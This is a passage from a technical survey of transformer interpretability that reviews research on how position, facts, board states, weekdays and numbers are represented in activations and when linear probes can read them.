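Both groups used classifiers with a hidden ReLU layer, so they showed that position is present but not that a linear probe can read it. A linear probe can't read position in the untrained network's first attention layer, because reversing the sign of every input vector reverses the sign of the output and leaves its length unchanged. Any weighted sum of the output therefore averages zero at every position, and the best linear regression would give the same estimate for every token. Position becomes linearly readable only after a nonlinear step computes something like the output's length. A fixed marker at the start of every text would break this sign symmetry.

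Variance is a less reliable guide to token order after training. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained small transformers on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. Ordering pairs of tokens by the variance of their last-layer activations gave the right order only 43 to 85% of the time, depending on the task. They point instead to the similarity between neighbouring tokens, which average nearly the same vectors. For equally weighted averages of perpendicular vectors, the cosine similarity between positions $m$ and $m+k$ is $\sqrt{m/(m+k)}$, which is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11 and 0.71 for positions 10 and 20.

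Zuo and colleagues compared a token's activation with those of two earlier tokens. In all four of their main tasks, the closer token had the more similar activation at least 76% of the time in every layer, both before and after training. A probe that reads one token at a time can't make this comparison. When they trained a nonlinear probe on strings of some digits and tested it on strings of other digits, it did poorly on the activations of untrained networks. It did much better when they gave it each token's similarity to the last token instead.

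### Separating position from content

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, provide evidence that is closer to what a linear probe needs. They ran thousands of texts through pretrained models and split each activation into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

$h_{c,t}$ is the activation at position $t$ of text $c$, and $\mu$ is the average of all activations. The position part $\text{pos}_t$ is the average activation at position $t$ across all texts, minus $\mu$. The context part $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average activation across all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual contains everything else, including much of what is specific to individual tokens. A linear probe can read position if the $\text{pos}_t$ vectors differ from each other by more than the other parts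 vary along the same directions.

In GPT-2, the position vectors form a smooth spiral that occupies about 11 dimensions. They are nearly perpendicular to the context vectors, which cluster by topic. A probe for either topic or position can therefore ignore the other almost completely. The table gives the results for four models on web text, averaged over layers. For comparison, Song and Zhong put the cosine similarity of random vectors at about 0.1.

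| Model | Encoding | Size of position part relative to activations | Cosine similarity of position and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Position is much more prominent in the two models that add a position encoding to the residual stream. One would expect this from the design, but the models also differ in size and training data.

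The position vectors in GPT-2 vary slowly from one position to the next. Training could have given these learned encodings any shape, but the ten lowest frequencies account for over 99% of the pattern of similarities between positions. This smoothness depends on the data. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers, the position vectors jumped between neighbouring positions, and the ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the pattern. They found the same with relative encodings. Language data therefore seem to favour smooth position encodings.

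### Fast and slow rotations

Rotary encodings also include both fast and slow rotations, and a head can use either. For example, a head can attend to the previous token if its queries and keys line up when the tokens are one step apart. For a pair of dimensions that turns $g$ radians per token, the score at distance $n$ is proportional to $\cos(g(n-1))$. With the fastest rotation, $g = 1$, the previous token scores 1 and the tokens on either side of it score 0.54. With $g = 1/10{,}000$, the scores differ by only five billionths, which is too little for the head to single out the previous token.

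In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) measured the average length of each rotated pair of dimensions in the queries and keys of the language model Gemma 7B. A pair's length limits how much it can affect the attention score. The slowest-rotating pairs were the longest in every layer. A few heads relied on the fastest pairs instead, and these heads attended to the current or previous token, whatever it was. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head can't do this without a positional encoding, because when a text repeats a single token, all the keys are the same and the head attends evenly to every position.

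They suggest that the slow pairs carry meaning, because distance hardly affects them. To test this, they trained 2-billion-parameter models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs didn't rotate at all. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.44, compared with 4.46 for ordinary rotary encodings and 4.86 for no encoding. The slowest rotations were unnecessary at this text length, though the improvement from removing them was tiny.

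Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, extended the analysis to models from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families. They swapped blocks of text and checked whether a head's attention moved with the content or stayed at the same position. Heads whose attention followed the content used slow rotations, while those whose attention stayed in place used moderately fast ones. Heads that used the fastest rotations spread their attention almost evenly, which differs from what Barbero and colleagues saw in Gemma 7B. Urrutia and colleagues also trained single-head transformers in which they controlled the rotations available to the head. These models did badly on tasks about position when they had only slow rotations, and worse on tasks about content when they had only fast ones.

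How much of the available range of frequencies a model uses depends on its position encoding. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that a 253-million-parameter model with rotary encodings used only a few frequencies, not including the highest, while a similar model whose encoding separates matching by content from matching by position used a broader set that included the highest. *AdaRoPE* (2026) also finds that an attention head uses a narrow band of frequencies, and gives a Fourier argument that the band depends on how long a stretch of text the head covers.

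### What rotary encodings leave in the residual stream

Rotary encodings rotate only the queries and keys in each attention head. They don't add a position vector to the residual stream or rotate the values that the head writes out, so they can affect a probe on the residual stream only through the attention weights. For instance, a head that attends to the previous token can copy that token's identity into the current token's activation, where a probe may be able to read it.

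Rotary models still distinguish absolute positions. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much knowing two tokens' absolute positions, as well as the distance between them, improved predictions of a head's attention. The largest improvement in explained variance for any head was 0.05 in a Llama model, 0.11 in a Qwen model and 0.24 in a Mistral model. The effect was concentrated in the first 25 tokens.

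To find the source of the effect, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask without retraining the models. Over the first five tokens, they attributed 80% of the effect in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral to the mask, and the rest to position information in the residual stream. This split assumes that the two contributions add up. Part of the residual-stream contribution came from the first token, which can attend only to itself and so has the same activation whatever follows. Replacing the embedding of the start marker in a Llama model removed 40% of the residual-stream contribution at the earliest positions.

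The best-controlled comparison of encodings is in *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026), which studied three models with 665 million parameters and the same training. The first used rotary encodings and full attention in every layer. In the second, half of the layers could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. The third had the same restriction and also had no rotary encodings in its full-attention layers. Linear probes suggested that the third model represented an item's place in a list less well.

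The models' behaviour changed too. Enouen and Galhotra gave each model a list of objects in boxes and asked which box held a certain object. They copied an activation from a run on an altered list to see whether the model found the answer by its place in the list or by its content. The ratio of place-based to content-based answers was 0.30 with rotary encodings everywhere and 0.40 with restricted attention, but only 0.14 when the full-attention layers also had no encoding. Since the training was the same, the difference must come from the architecture. This is direct evidence that architecture can affect how well a network represents a feature, though the feature here is order itself.

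### Predicting the shape of the activations

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived the layout of a small transformer's activations from the limits of attention. They trained single-layer transformers to predict the next token of a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state the predictor can't see. The process, called Mess3, has three states, each with its own token. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the new state's token with probability $\alpha$, and each of the other two tokens with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$.

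An ideal predictor keeps track of how probable each state is. These three probabilities, its belief, sum to 1, so they define a point in a triangle. When token $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule changes the belief $\eta$ to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(z)}$ is the probability of moving from one particular state to another and emitting $z$. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal in the triangle.

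Bayes' rule needs the previous belief at every step, whereas an attention layer handles all tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a sum of separate corrections:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any token, one third for each state, and $\Pr(S_d \mid z_s)$ is the belief about the current state given only the token at position $s$. In Mess3, a token's correction shrinks with each further step to $1 - 3x$ times its previous value.

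The two equations agree after one token and then drift apart. With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, they give these probabilities for the state that prefers token 0:

| Tokens so far | Bayes' rule | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| a long run of 0s | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The trained transformers matched the predictions closely. Attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and fell by a factor of about $1-3x$ per step. The value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, at the corners of a triangle. After attention, the top principal components of the activations showed the fractal that the sum of corrections predicts. After the nonlinear layer that follows, they showed the fractal of the ideal beliefs. The match after attention was closest for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside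 that range. Piotrowski and colleagues have no equation for the nonlinear step, which stretches some parts of the first fractal and compresses others.

From one 0 to two, the sum of corrections and the ideal belief rise by similar amounts, but from three 0s to a long run of them, the sum rises by 0.10 and the ideal belief by only 0.03. No single linear rule can therefore convert the sum into the ideal belief, so a linear probe for the ideal belief should work better on the final activations than on the intermediate ones.

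The number of attention heads also mattered. If $x$ is above one third, the process usually leaves its current state, so $1-3x$ is negative and the corrections alternate in sign from one step to the next. Attention weights can't be negative, and a transformer with one head formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted less well. In a transformer with two heads, the heads' values pointed in opposite directions, and one head covered the even distances while the other covered the odd. The geometry then matched the prediction.

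The sequences had at most ten tokens, and no such equations exist for natural language. In this setting, the limits of attention determined the intermediate shape, and the task determined the final shape. Researchers have found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks, which fits Lee and Kondor's theorem that networks with identical outputs have linearly equivalent final layers.

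## What pushes a transformer to store concepts as directions?

A standard transformer's output layer is linear, so whatever the model reliably predicts must be linearly readable from the last layer. Nothing comparable forces concepts in earlier layers to have directions, yet many do. Researchers have proposed three reasons: the linear maps in the architecture, the next-token objective, and the frequency of concepts in the training data. The architecture and objective help explain why directions are common, but a concept's frequency and usefulness for prediction are better indicators of whether it gets one.

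### Linear maps in the architecture

Apart from normalisation, every part of a transformer that reads the residual stream starts with a linear map, such as the matrices that produce an attention head's queries, keys and values. Another linear map carries the values back into the stream. The output layer multiplies the last activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get each token's score. A later component can therefore read a concept that has its own direction in one linear step, but it needs a nonlinear step first to read an XOR-type concept.

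Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn this observation into a theorem, which they name Invariant Subspace Necessity. Let $h(c)$ be the activation in context $c$, and $f(c)$ the value of some feature there, such as which country the text refers to. The feature is "communicable" if several contexts share a value (for example, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower") and some weight vector $w$ satisfies

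$$w \cdot h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c,$$

where $g$ turns each value of the feature into a number. The theorem states that the information about a communicable feature lies in a subspace that is the same for all contexts.

If two contexts have the same value of the feature, their activations have the same dot product with $w$. So $w \cdot (h(c_1) - h(c_2)) = 0$, and the activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. Everything the readout receives about the feature lies along $w$, which is the same in every context.

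The theorem's conclusion is very close to its assumption, because the equation for $w$ already amounts to an exact linear probe. The theorem doesn't apply to entangled features, such as the XOR of two bits, because they aren't communicable, so it can't be used to predict which features will be linearly readable. The network could still use entangled features, since a later nonlinear layer can decode them. Saurez and colleagues make an exception for features that act through nonlinear gating, such as those that determine where a head attends.

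They also argue that a word's activation points along the direction for its concept, so the activation for "France" gives the France direction. This doesn't strictly follow, because that activation also carries other features, but it is easy to test. In LLaMA3-8B, Saurez and colleagues compared the vectors for class names with those for descriptions that avoid the name. On four datasets, in 86 to 98% of attention heads, the names were closer to descriptions of their own class than to descriptions of other classes.

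Without any training, the best head in LLaMA3-8B used the names' directions to sort descriptions into five countries with 83% accuracy, and sentences into six emotions with 52%. The best head in GPT-2 Small reached only 25% on six groups of animals, where guessing would give 17%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many heads. They are good evidence that larger models reuse directions across contexts, but they don't show that the architecture is the reason.

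### A transformer with a nonlinear output layer

Saurez and colleagues tested the architectural explanation more directly by replacing the linear output layer, called the unembedding, with a small nonlinear network. They trained a two-layer transformer with this change on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations that the nonlinear network took as input, without letting the probe's training affect the transformer.

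The nonlinear head reached about 95% accuracy on problems held out from training, and the linear probe about 20%. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time, so some information about the answer was linearly readable, but most of it required a nonlinear readout. This gap can't occur with an ordinary linear output layer.

With some random seeds, the transformer arranged its embeddings in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. In other runs with the same design, task and training method, the answer was entangled. A nonlinear head evidently allows linear structure but doesn't require it.

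This is one small task, and it concerns the answer the network was trained to give, just before the output. It may still be informative about the middle layers of ordinary language models, because the layers above them act as a nonlinear head. A concept that only those later layers use could stay entangled in the middle layers, for the same reason the quotient did here.

### What next-token training adds

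In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) attribute linear structure to the training objective and gradient descent, and write that it is "not specific to the choice of model architecture". In their model of language, each token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and male. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royal but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

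The model predicts token $y$ after context $x$ with probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}},$$

where $f(x)$ is the final activation and $g(y)$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. A concept is linear in the unembedding if changing it always shifts $g$ in the same direction. For gender, $g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})$ would have to be parallel to $g(\text{man}) - g(\text{woman})$.

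Jiang and colleagues give two arguments for this. One uses contexts that leave gender open. The denominators cancel in a ratio of probabilities, so

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \left[g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\right].$$

Suppose this number is the same for every such context and every male–female pair. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the differences for two pairs, then $f(x) \cdot (\Delta_1 - \Delta_2) = 0$ for all these contexts, so $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ can differ only in directions orthogonal to every such $f(x)$. The number is the same across contexts and pairs if concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they often aren't.

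The other argument uses contexts that fix the concept, and needs no independence. Let $w_1$ be the final activation when the context fixes the answer as "yes", and $w_0$ when it fixes it as "no". For a pair of tokens that differ only in this concept, with difference $\Delta$, the wrong token should have probability zero. A softmax can only approach zero, by making $\Delta \cdot w_1$ ever larger and $\Delta \cdot w_0$ ever more negative. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem with the loss $e^{-\Delta \cdot w_1} + e^{\Delta \cdot w_0}$ for each pair. Gradient descent then moves $\Delta$ in proportion to

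$$e^{-\Delta \cdot w_1}\, w_1 - e^{\Delta \cdot w_0}\, w_0.$$

Every update is a combination of $w_1$ and $w_0$, which are the same for all pairs. As $\Delta$ grows, its starting value matters less, and its direction approaches the one that separates $w_1$ from $w_0$ by the widest margin. The cosine similarity between any two pairs' differences therefore tends to 1.

The result so far is about the unembedding, which a probe doesn't read, and it assumes that $w_1$ and $w_0$ are fixed. Jiang and colleagues also prove that if the activations train at the same time as the unembedding, starting from perpendicular vectors of equal length, then $w_1 - w_0$ lines up with the same direction.

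In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarities were between 0.97 and 1. LLaMA-2 fitted the theory less well. The average difference between its final activations for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with French–Spanish word pairs than with unrelated pairs. But the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that natural language is more complicated than their model, and that abstract concepts may not be one-dimensional.

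The theory treats $f$ as a lookup table with a separate trainable vector for each context, so it leaves out the layers and covers only the final activation and the unembedding. This is why architecture plays so small a part in its conclusion. The only architectural choice it keeps is the linear output layer, which Saurez and colleagues replaced. Their modular division result is therefore compatible with Jiang's proof, although they designed the experiment to test a rival hypothesis.

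The theory also requires a concept to be visible in the next token, as gender and language often are. The next token usually doesn't show whether the preceding statement was false, so the theory gives little reason to expect a direction for falsehood.

### Too many features for one layer

In Jiang's main simulations, the activation had as many dimensions as there were concepts. Language models probably have to store far more features in a layer than it has neurons, which Garg and colleagues, among others, call superposition. The resulting interference affects some features more than others.

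Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, each either present or absent. One layout spreads the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is then −0.5, and a probe along the first feature's direction gives these scores:

| Other features present | First feature absent | First feature present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | −1 | 0 |

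A positive score identifies the feature correctly except when all three features are present, because their directions then cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input. Another layout gives the first feature its own neuron and puts the other two at opposite ends of the second neuron. The first feature is then always readable, but the other two cancel whenever they occur together. If the features are independent and each is present in a tenth of inputs, the even layout fails on one input in a thousand, while the second layout fails on one in a hundred.

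*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) proposes a law for which features training preserves. It assumes a fixed dictionary of interactions (combinations of simpler features) that must pass through a low-dimensional bottleneck. Under this law, next-token training preferentially preserves directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. When the directions are orthogonal, a direction's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is.

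A simpler case with squared error shows where such a product could come from. Suppose that a layer can pass on only some of many uncorrelated features, and that leaving out feature $i$ adds $u_i z_i$ to the error of a prediction, where $z_i$ is the feature's value. Leaving it out then adds $u_i^2\, \mathbb{E}[z_i^2]$ to the mean squared error, which is a measure of how useful the feature is multiplied by a measure of how common it is. Keeping the features with the largest products minimizes the error.

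| Feature | Present in | Cost when missing | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% of inputs | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 10% of inputs | 10 | 1.0 |
| C | 1% of inputs | 20 | 0.2 |

A layer with room for two features should keep A and B, even though C does the most damage when it is missing. Concepts that matter for safety may often resemble C.

When directions aren't orthogonal, the law selects a subspace of the interactions after whitening, which rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance. It no longer ranks individual named features, so a concept such as politeness may lie partly inside the subspace and partly outside.

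The directions the theory identified were the most linearly readable ones in synthetic tasks, in transformers trained for the purpose, and in pretrained language models. In the controlled settings, they were also the best directions for steering (changing a model's behaviour by shifting its activations). None of the other explanations comes as close to predicting which concepts a probe can read. But the law treats the dictionary of interactions as fixed from the start, so it doesn't explain how the network comes to compute them, which is where a bias towards simple functions would have its effect.

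### Frequent and rare facts

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a concept appears in real training data against how linearly a model represents it. The paper studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, in the language models OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

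When a model completes "The largest city of France is", it turns a middle-layer activation $s$ for "France" into a final activation $o$ from which it predicts "Paris". The computation in between is nonlinear. Merullo and colleagues approximated it by a single linear map for the whole relation,

$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

They estimated $W$ by measuring how small changes in $s$ alter $o$, averaging the result over eight examples, and rescaling it. They tested the map mainly by using it to edit one subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar rather than the trumpet. The fraction of edits that work is the relation's causality score.

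A good linear map implies that linear probes exist. If $u$ is the unembedding vector for "Paris", the map gives that answer the score

$$u \cdot (Ws + b) = (W^\top u) \cdot s + u \cdot b,$$

which is a weighted sum of the middle-layer activation plus an offset. So if the map reproduces the model's answers, it is also a multiclass linear probe for them. The converse doesn't hold, because a probe trained on labels could find weights that work where this approximation fails.

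Merullo and colleagues searched about two trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for some 10,000 terms to count how often subjects and objects occurred together. A relation's causality score correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences of its pairs ($r = 0.82$) than with the frequency of its subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59). Relations were almost perfectly linear, with an average causality above 0.9, once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, relations that passed the threshold early usually became linear early.

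The relation between a country and its largest city was among the most linear. The relation between a star and its constellation was among the least linear, and its pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the constellation correctly 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the relation's causality score was only 44%. The model could evidently recall many of these facts without storing them in a form that one linear map could capture.

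Such cases are rare, though. In the fully trained model, accuracy and causality differed by only 11 percentage points on average, and they correlated at 0.74 in OLMo-7B, so it is hard to tell whether frequency makes a relation linear or helps the model learn it. Merullo and colleagues found some evidence that linearity carries information about frequency beyond what the model's accuracy and probabilities carry. They used how well the linear maps worked to estimate how often an object's name appeared in the training data. For relations that the estimator hadn't seen, the estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Estimates based only on the model's accuracy and probabilities did about 30 percentage points worse.

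All of this evidence is correlational, since nobody varied the frequencies. Common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how many possible answers they have. Co-occurrence also mixes the two factors in the commonness-times-usefulness law, because when a pair appears often, knowing the relation often improves prediction.

### Data, targets and architecture in one equation

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) offers a theory that includes the inputs, the training targets and the architecture. A network receives objects that differ in shape and colour. The shape direction for red objects is the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and the shape direction for blue objects is defined the same way. The cosine similarity $\alpha$ between the two directions is 1 if shape has the same direction for both colours.

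This matters for a probe whose training data are narrow. Suppose a probe learns shape from red objects only and then has to classify blue ones, with its threshold recentred for them. Its error rate is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\|u\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\|u\|$ is the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles, $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue objects' scores, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If $\|u\|/2\sigma = 3$, the error is 0.1% for $\alpha = 1$ and 50% for $\alpha = 0$. A probe trained on both colours could still do well, so a low $\alpha$ doesn't mean that shape is entangled.

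The two directions diverge if the activations also encode the XOR of shape and colour, because that component moves red squares and blue squares in opposite directions. If $\nu$ is the strength of the XOR component divided by the strength of the shape component, then

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}.$$

Yang and colleagues solved the training of a linear network under squared error, assuming that its output weights are always at their best values and that the data are symmetric in the two concepts. Let $\nu_x$ be the ratio in the raw inputs and $\nu_y$ the ratio in the targets. After training, the last of $L$ hidden layers has

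$$\nu = \nu_x^{\frac{1}{L+1}}\; \nu_y^{\frac{L}{L+1}}.$$

If the targets depend only on shape and colour, $\nu_y = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. Next-token prediction has noisier targets, since each is one token drawn from many that could have followed. The table uses $\nu_x = 4$ and $\nu_y = 0.04$, so XOR dominates the inputs but is only weakly present in the targets. The error rates are again for $\|u\|/2\sigma = 3$.

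| Hidden layers | $\alpha$ | Error on the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw inputs) | −0.60 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.0% |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.4% |

Greater depth therefore shifts the balance from the geometry of the inputs towards that of the targets, even in a linear network. In small image networks, the final $\alpha$ was also higher in deeper networks and in later layers. In theory, a network with very small starting weights can stay near $\alpha = 1$ for a long time, even if it would eventually settle much lower. In the image networks, the highest $\alpha$ reached during training fell as the starting weights grew.

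Changing only the nonlinear function, with the data and the objective fixed, can alter how well a probe generalises. Yang and colleagues compared ReLU with the S-shaped function erf in very wide networks with one hidden layer. The erf networks behaved much like linear ones. With ReLU, targets that specify just shape and colour guarantee $\alpha = 1$ only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1. At $\nu_x = 4$, their formula gives an $\alpha$ of about −0.08, so the two shape directions are almost perpendicular, whereas a linear network would have made them parallel.

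They also proved that if $\alpha$ is positive, applying ReLU or erf to the activations of such a network never brings the two directions closer to parallel, and usually makes them less parallel. To test this in real transformers, they switched off the nonlinear function in the block just before the activations they measured, without retraining. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, $\alpha$ rose for all 18 concepts tested, each of which was a difference between two languages, such as English and Spanish ("man" and "hombre"). Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. In the vision transformer DINOv3, $\alpha$ rose or stayed the same in every layer.

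### Telling the explanations apart

For the last layer, the architectural and objective-based explanations are nearly the same. Jiang's proof needs a linear output layer, and the theorem of Saurez and colleagues applies only if the network encodes the feature, which the objective makes it do. The explanations differ for the middle layers. To test them, one could train transformers on the same text with linear and nonlinear output heads, then probe every layer. If the linear maps between layers cause concepts to be stored as directions, concepts in the middle layers should be about equally readable with either head. If the softmax output layer is the cause, concepts should be harder to read throughout the network with the nonlinear head.

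Researchers could also test the effect of frequency by adding invented facts to the training text at controlled rates, with rare and common versions of the same relation. They could then check whether the linear map appears at the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found. In a second test, they could add a property that is common but never affects the next token. If commonness alone is enough to give a property a direction, a probe should read this one easily. The commonness-times-usefulness law instead predicts that it would be among the first to lose its direction in a crowded layer.

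## Which concepts are stored in a form that a single direction misses?

Networks encode some concepts as products of other features, as points on a circle, or in units that a researcher wouldn't think to probe. A linear probe can then fail even though the activations contain the information. In the best-studied cases, the representation's shape seems to come mostly from the training data and the task rather than the architecture.

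### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them in a line. OthelloGPT, mentioned earlier, is an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves. Its developers found that nonlinear probes could read the contents of each square but linear probes could not, and concluded that the network stored the board nonlinearly.

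In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, using "mine" for the discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. The table gives the accuracy range across the eight layers.

| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common content for that square and move | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
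| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

Even the 75% is less impressive than it looks. On average over a full game, slightly more than half of the squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 73%.

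Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc's colour, $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then

$$c = m\,t.$$

This is an XOR-type combination, so colour can be entangled in the same activations from which a linear probe reads "mine".

The result also depends on which positions the probe is trained on. If Black were about to move in all of them, $c$ and $m$ would be the same label, and a linear probe for colour would look almost perfect. But it would get the colour of nearly every disc wrong in positions where White was about to move.

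To test whether the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues pushed its activations from "yours" towards "mine" for one square, or the reverse, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the push.

The most likely reason for this encoding is that Othello has the same rules for both players. A network that tracks "mine" and "yours" can find legal moves in the same way on every turn. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested other versions of the game in *MetaOthello*. One version flips only the outermost enclosed discs, and another removes enclosed discs from the board. Linear probes could still read "mine", "yours" and "empty". The explanation predicts this result because players take turns in every version.

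Chawla and colleagues also trained one network on two versions of a game with the same rules but scrambled move names. The probe directions for the two versions were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. After the rotation that best aligned them, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The move names therefore affected where in activation space the network stored the board, but not which features a linear probe could read.

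### Circles and helices

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as circles (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). A circle lies in a plane, so a linear probe can still read either of its two coordinates, but one direction cannot capture the whole feature. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists stranger shapes, such as the concentric shells in which one recurrent network stores token position.

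To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a linear probe to map the activation for day $k$ to the point $(\cos(2\pi k/7), \sin(2\pi k/7))$. Then they moved this point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

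*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes $6 + 8 = 14$ and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result into an unrelated addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The model represents the month in the question on a circle, but it represents the answer on a circle only several layers after the addition.

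The parts of the circle between the days don't seem to encode anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size.

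Gupta and colleagues also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The activations therefore contain the time of day, but a researcher who looked only at the weekday plane would miss it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle.

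Numbers have a more complicated shape. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a weighted sum of $a$ itself and the waves

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers as a generalised helix, which combines a line with circles. In GPT-J, the researchers ran an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with one fitted to the helix for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the score of the right answer.

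| Replacement | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.3 |
| Helix | 7.2 |
| Leading principal components | 6.1 |
| Polynomial | 3.1 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But for multiplication by 1.5, the unshuffled helix did worse than the principal components, so it misses some of the structure.

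The wave with $T = 2$, the fastest possible on whole numbers, is $+1$ for even numbers and $-1$ for odd ones, so a linear probe can read whether a number is even. The slower waves were larger, but the model also contained the fast ones. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit decimal notation, which comes from the data rather than the transformer.

### What a seven-day circle hides

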